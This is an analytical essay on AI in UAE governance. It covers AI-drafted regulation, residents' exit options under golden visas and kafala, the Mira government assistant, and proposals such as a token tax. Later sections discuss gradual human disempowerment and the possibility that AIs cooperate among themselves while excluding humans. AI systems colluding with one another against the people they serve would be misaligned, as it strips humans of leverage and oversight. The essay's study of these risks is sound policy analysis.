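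AI will also help to write laws. A Regulatory Intelligence Office, which UAE Legislation places under the Cabinet's secretariat, is building an AI system for drafting regulations. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* describes a January 2026 white paper's vision of a live digital copy of all the country's laws and court rulings. AI would find gaps and conflicts, draft new text within limits that people set, and measure each law's effects against chosen metrics. An authorised person would stay in charge at every critical point.

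The choice of metrics could matter more than the drafting. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, evolved rules raised a score that mostly measured output. If officials kept adjusting a law to raise investment, investment would probably rise, but they would account for the law's effect on tenants only if somebody had decided to measure it.

### Who can leave, and on what terms

Foreigners make up about 88 per cent of the UAE's population, according to the market strategist Marko Kolanovic in Fortune (2026), and none of them can vote. Citizens can vote only if they are on a list that the rulers approve, and these voters elect half of the 40 members of an advisory council. Most residents can therefore influence the government mainly by leaving, and prospective residents by not coming.

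The government has good reason to care whether foreign residents stay, because they do most of the work, rent most of the flats and fill the shops. The Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank quoted by DW, expects expatriate departures to do outsized economic damage. The UAE competes with places such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia for investors and professionals, partly through business zones with their own courts. Foreign direct investment reached 177 billion dirhams ($48 billion) in 2025, according to Gulf News.

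But the terms the UAE offers foreigners depend on whom it wants to attract. The table compares the terms of the long-term "golden" visa, under rules in force since 2022, with those for a typical low-paid worker under the *kafala* system, in which an employer sponsors a foreigner's residence.

| | Investor or well-paid professional | Low-paid worker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of permit | Up to 10 years, renewable | Usually 2 years |
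| Main requirement | Property worth 2 million dirhams ($545,000), or a skilled job paying 30,000 dirhams a month | A job with a sponsoring employer |
| If the job ends | The permit doesn't depend on one employer | Must find a new sponsor within a grace period or leave |
| Family | Can bring them | Often earns too little to qualify |
| Time spent abroad | No limit | Permit normally lapses after six months |

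Reforms have loosened sponsorship, and since 2016 many workers who meet certain conditions have been able to change employers without the old employer's permission. A labour law that took effect in 2022 bans employers from keeping workers' passports or charging them for recruitment, and since 2023 a compulsory insurance scheme has paid part of the wages of people who lose their jobs. A separate law covers domestic workers. Unions and strikes remain illegal, and many workers arrive in debt to recruiters in their home countries, where Emirati inspectors have no authority.

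The war that began on 28 February 2026 showed who could leave the UAE. Iran answered American and Israeli strikes by attacking Gulf states. By April about one in eight British residents had left the UAE, according to The New Arab's *One in eight Britons left UAE amid Iran war* (2026). Dubai lost 61,000 residents, or a little over 1 per cent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that migrant workers stayed while many wealthier people fled, and that migrants made up most of the Gulf's civilian dead at that point. *Migrant workers in Dubai bear economic brunt of Iran war* (Batrawy, 2026) found that migrants also bore much of the economic damage.

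Sponsorship explains only part of this. Oman Observer's *'No other option'* (2026) describes workers who stayed because they had poor prospects at home, where pay is lower. Going home would have been a bad choice for many of them even if their permits had been as flexible as an investor's. As in the kibbutz example, managers can take the most from the people with the worst alternatives.

Dubai's population recovered quickly and reached a record 4.73 million in July, according to Semafor. This is fairly strong evidence that many foreigners still think Dubai is worth the risk. It is weaker evidence that the government serves them well, because high untaxed wages would also bring people back, and those who left did so because of missiles, not poor government service.

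### Why one app may serve a surgeon and a cleaner

Suppose a better service costs $500 a year per person. It lowers the chance that a surgeon leaves in a given year by 5 percentage points, and the chance that a cleaner leaves by 1 point. Replacing a surgeon would cost the country $50,000, and replacing a cleaner $1,000. The service therefore saves an average of $2,500 a year per surgeon and $10 per cleaner. A government that cared only about these savings would provide the service to surgeons but not to cleaners.

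With software, a government can serve more people at little extra cost. Once the government has built Mira to please surgeons, adding the cleaner might cost a few dollars a year. The cleaner may even gain more from it than a surgeon, who can already pay someone to deal with officials. A cleaner who reads only Bengali may struggle with a form in Arabic or English. Competition for a small group of mobile people could therefore improve paperwork for everyone.

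But low-paid workers lack many things besides paperwork, such as cooler working hours, safer housing and an inspector who visits the building site. These all cost money for each worker. So does the freedom to bargain for higher pay, and employers would bear that cost. An app can tell a worker in any language how to report unpaid wages, but whether the worker gets the money depends on what officials do next.

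Satisfaction and trust figures can't show who is served well. Federal services reported 92 per cent satisfaction with priority services, and 86 per cent of people in the UAE told a survey by the public relations firm Edelman that they trust the government to do the right thing, compared with 53 per cent across 28 other countries. Respondents may have been sincere in both cases. But people who dislike the country tend to go home, so they drop out of the sample, and people whose permits depend on the state may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

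### One system for identity, health and fines

The Cabinet's data policy lets government bodies collect a person's information once and share it, including with local authorities and the private sector. TAMM already tracks when someone's identity card, health insurance and car registration expire, and can pay their fines. Al-Ittihad's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) describes Mira as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services.

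Such a system makes small complaints easy. It also gives rulers some of the information that Hirschman thought only voice could provide, since they can learn exactly what is wrong at a clinic from thousands of reports about it. Residents gain no power over the rulers in return, which may be why an absolute monarchy is comfortable with the arrangement. Voice on larger questions may become riskier, because a complaint made through the app carries the person's name, and the same government renews that person's residence permit. These accounts contain no evidence that officials have punished anyone for a complaint to TAMM, but a worker deciding whether to report an employer can't be sure that doing so is safe.

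Government by AI agents could make leaving the country easier or harder. An agent that closes accounts, settles bills and cancels a permit in an afternoon would make it easier to leave, but the same records would make it easier to stop people at the airport. Emirati courts can already ban debtors from travelling, and a system that links debts to identity could apply such bans within seconds. In the cost model, this lowers c_k, the cost of making it harder to leave. For most residents, a job and a school place matter far more than data, and they will have to give a new country much of the same information anyway.

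Shared records could also show which residents are likely to leave. A government could then offer a better permit to a surgeon who has stopped renewing a lease, and offer nothing to people who have nowhere else to go. Private companies do this with discounts. A state that did it would make the service residents receive depend even more on how easily they can leave.

Residents may also want to use their own agents to deal with the government. If "exclusive" comes to mean that ministries accept requests only through Mira, residents will have to rely on the state's assistant, which would be a poor source of advice on whether Singapore offers a better deal.

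### When a state no longer needs its people

All of this assumes that the UAE needs surgeons and cleaners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines what happens when institutions stop needing people. It argues that people keep institutions in line deliberately, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, but also without intending to, because economies and states depend on human work and thought and so can't let the people who supply it fare too badly.

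States have depended on workers to pay taxes and soldiers to fight. If AI does the work, a state can fund itself by taxing AI profits, and Kulveit and colleagues think it would then have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. In their account, this could happen without any AI rebelling or malfunctioning, because each ministry and company would replace people when the machine was cheaper or better, and any that refused would lose to those that didn't.

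In Tiebout's model, towns compete for residents because residents are useful to them. If residents stop being useful, the usual case for competition is reversed, because the same competition gives governments a reason to spend less on them. Most countries are still far from that point. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

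In the UAE the change could be hard to notice. If the government needed fewer foreign accountants, it could stop renewing their permits instead of treating them worse. Those who remained would be the ones it still wanted, and satisfaction might rise. Citizens can't be made to leave so easily, but they have few formal ways to defend what the state gives them.

### What oil states can and can't show

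Some states already get most of their income from sources other than their people's work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare a future AI-funded government to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which they say have lost the incentive to look after their people. They write that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens.

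The UAE is another counterexample. Since 1999, one federal housing programme for citizens has issued more than 75,000 decisions worth over 54 billion dirhams, or about $196,000 each. The rulers do not need income tax from these families and could hire foreigners to do the families' jobs. They may want loyalty, fear unrest, or feel an obligation to their own people.

The evidence on democracy fits the comparison better. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, after allowing for income and religion. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They compared each country with its own past over much longer periods and found that growing oil wealth did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm appeared only after about 1970, when many governments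 took control of their oil from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

These findings suggest that rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes may treat them generously without giving them power. Extending this to AI is risky for two reasons. First, there are few Emirati citizens, so generosity costs the rulers relatively little. Second, oil replaces tax revenue but not labour, so no oil state has shown how a government behaves when it needs almost nobody. The UAE still needs millions of workers, and since 2014 it has required military service of its male citizens.

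### Cooperation among AIs

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. If many AI systems of similar power have to deal with one another repeatedly, those that keep their promises and punish cheats may do better than those that grab whatever they can. Human feelings about fairness plausibly have a similar origin. Competition among AIs might therefore sustain both cooperation and values that people would recognise.

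The Erfurt experiment gives this some support, because players moved to the group whose members punished free riders. But those players cooperated with people whose contributions they wanted. AIs might deal fairly with one another and leave out humans, who would have little to offer and no way to punish cheating. Similarly, Próspera and its investors have a detailed agreement that protects both sides, but the village next door is not a party to it. Humans could still be included in such an arrangement if they owned property that AIs respected, or if excluding them made an AI look untrustworthy to other AIs. Neither is certain, and the second depends on AIs seeing how another AI treats humans as a guide to how it would treat them.

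The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked when good values lose in competition even if AIs faithfully serve whoever directs them. Part of the answer is that decent people can often copy a ruthless rival's methods, saving, investing and defending themselves just as well, and enjoy the results later. But they lose when the winning method is one their values forbid, or when living by those values uses up resources that the rival reinvests in growth.

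Suppose two equally rich states each earn a return of 10 per cent a year on their AI systems. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 2 percentage points of the return on its people and grows by 8 per cent. After 50 years the second state is about 47 times as rich as when it started, though its share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 29 per cent. The second state's people lose only if wealth lets the first state dominate them, for example by buying up land or building a much larger army. An agreement between the two states on such matters would protect the second state better than cutting its spending on people.

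### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues want governments to act while they still need their citizens. They propose a token tax, a percentage surcharge on AI use at the point of sale (tokens are the chunks of text by which companies measure and bill language model use). Cloud companies, which run the models, would check and report the number of tokens.

The government would collect the tax where people use the AI, not where the model runs, so a provider couldn't avoid it by moving its computers to a country with lower taxes. This would remove one source of the rivalry that has shaped American corporate law. Poorer countries that host no large models would also receive revenue.

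The tax might do less to keep states dependent on people, because Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to produce other things, to avoid slowing investment. A company that replaced its accountants with agents would owe nothing on the agents' tokens. Other taxes on their list, such as one on companies that lay people off because of automation, would give employers a direct reason to keep workers but would be harder for authorities to audit.

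Under the token tax, the government would gain from having residents who can afford AI services, so it would still depend on them in one way. Because the UAE does not tax wages, this would give it another reason to want people to stay. The treasury would also gain more from a surgeon who uses a lot of AI than from a cleaner who uses hardly any.
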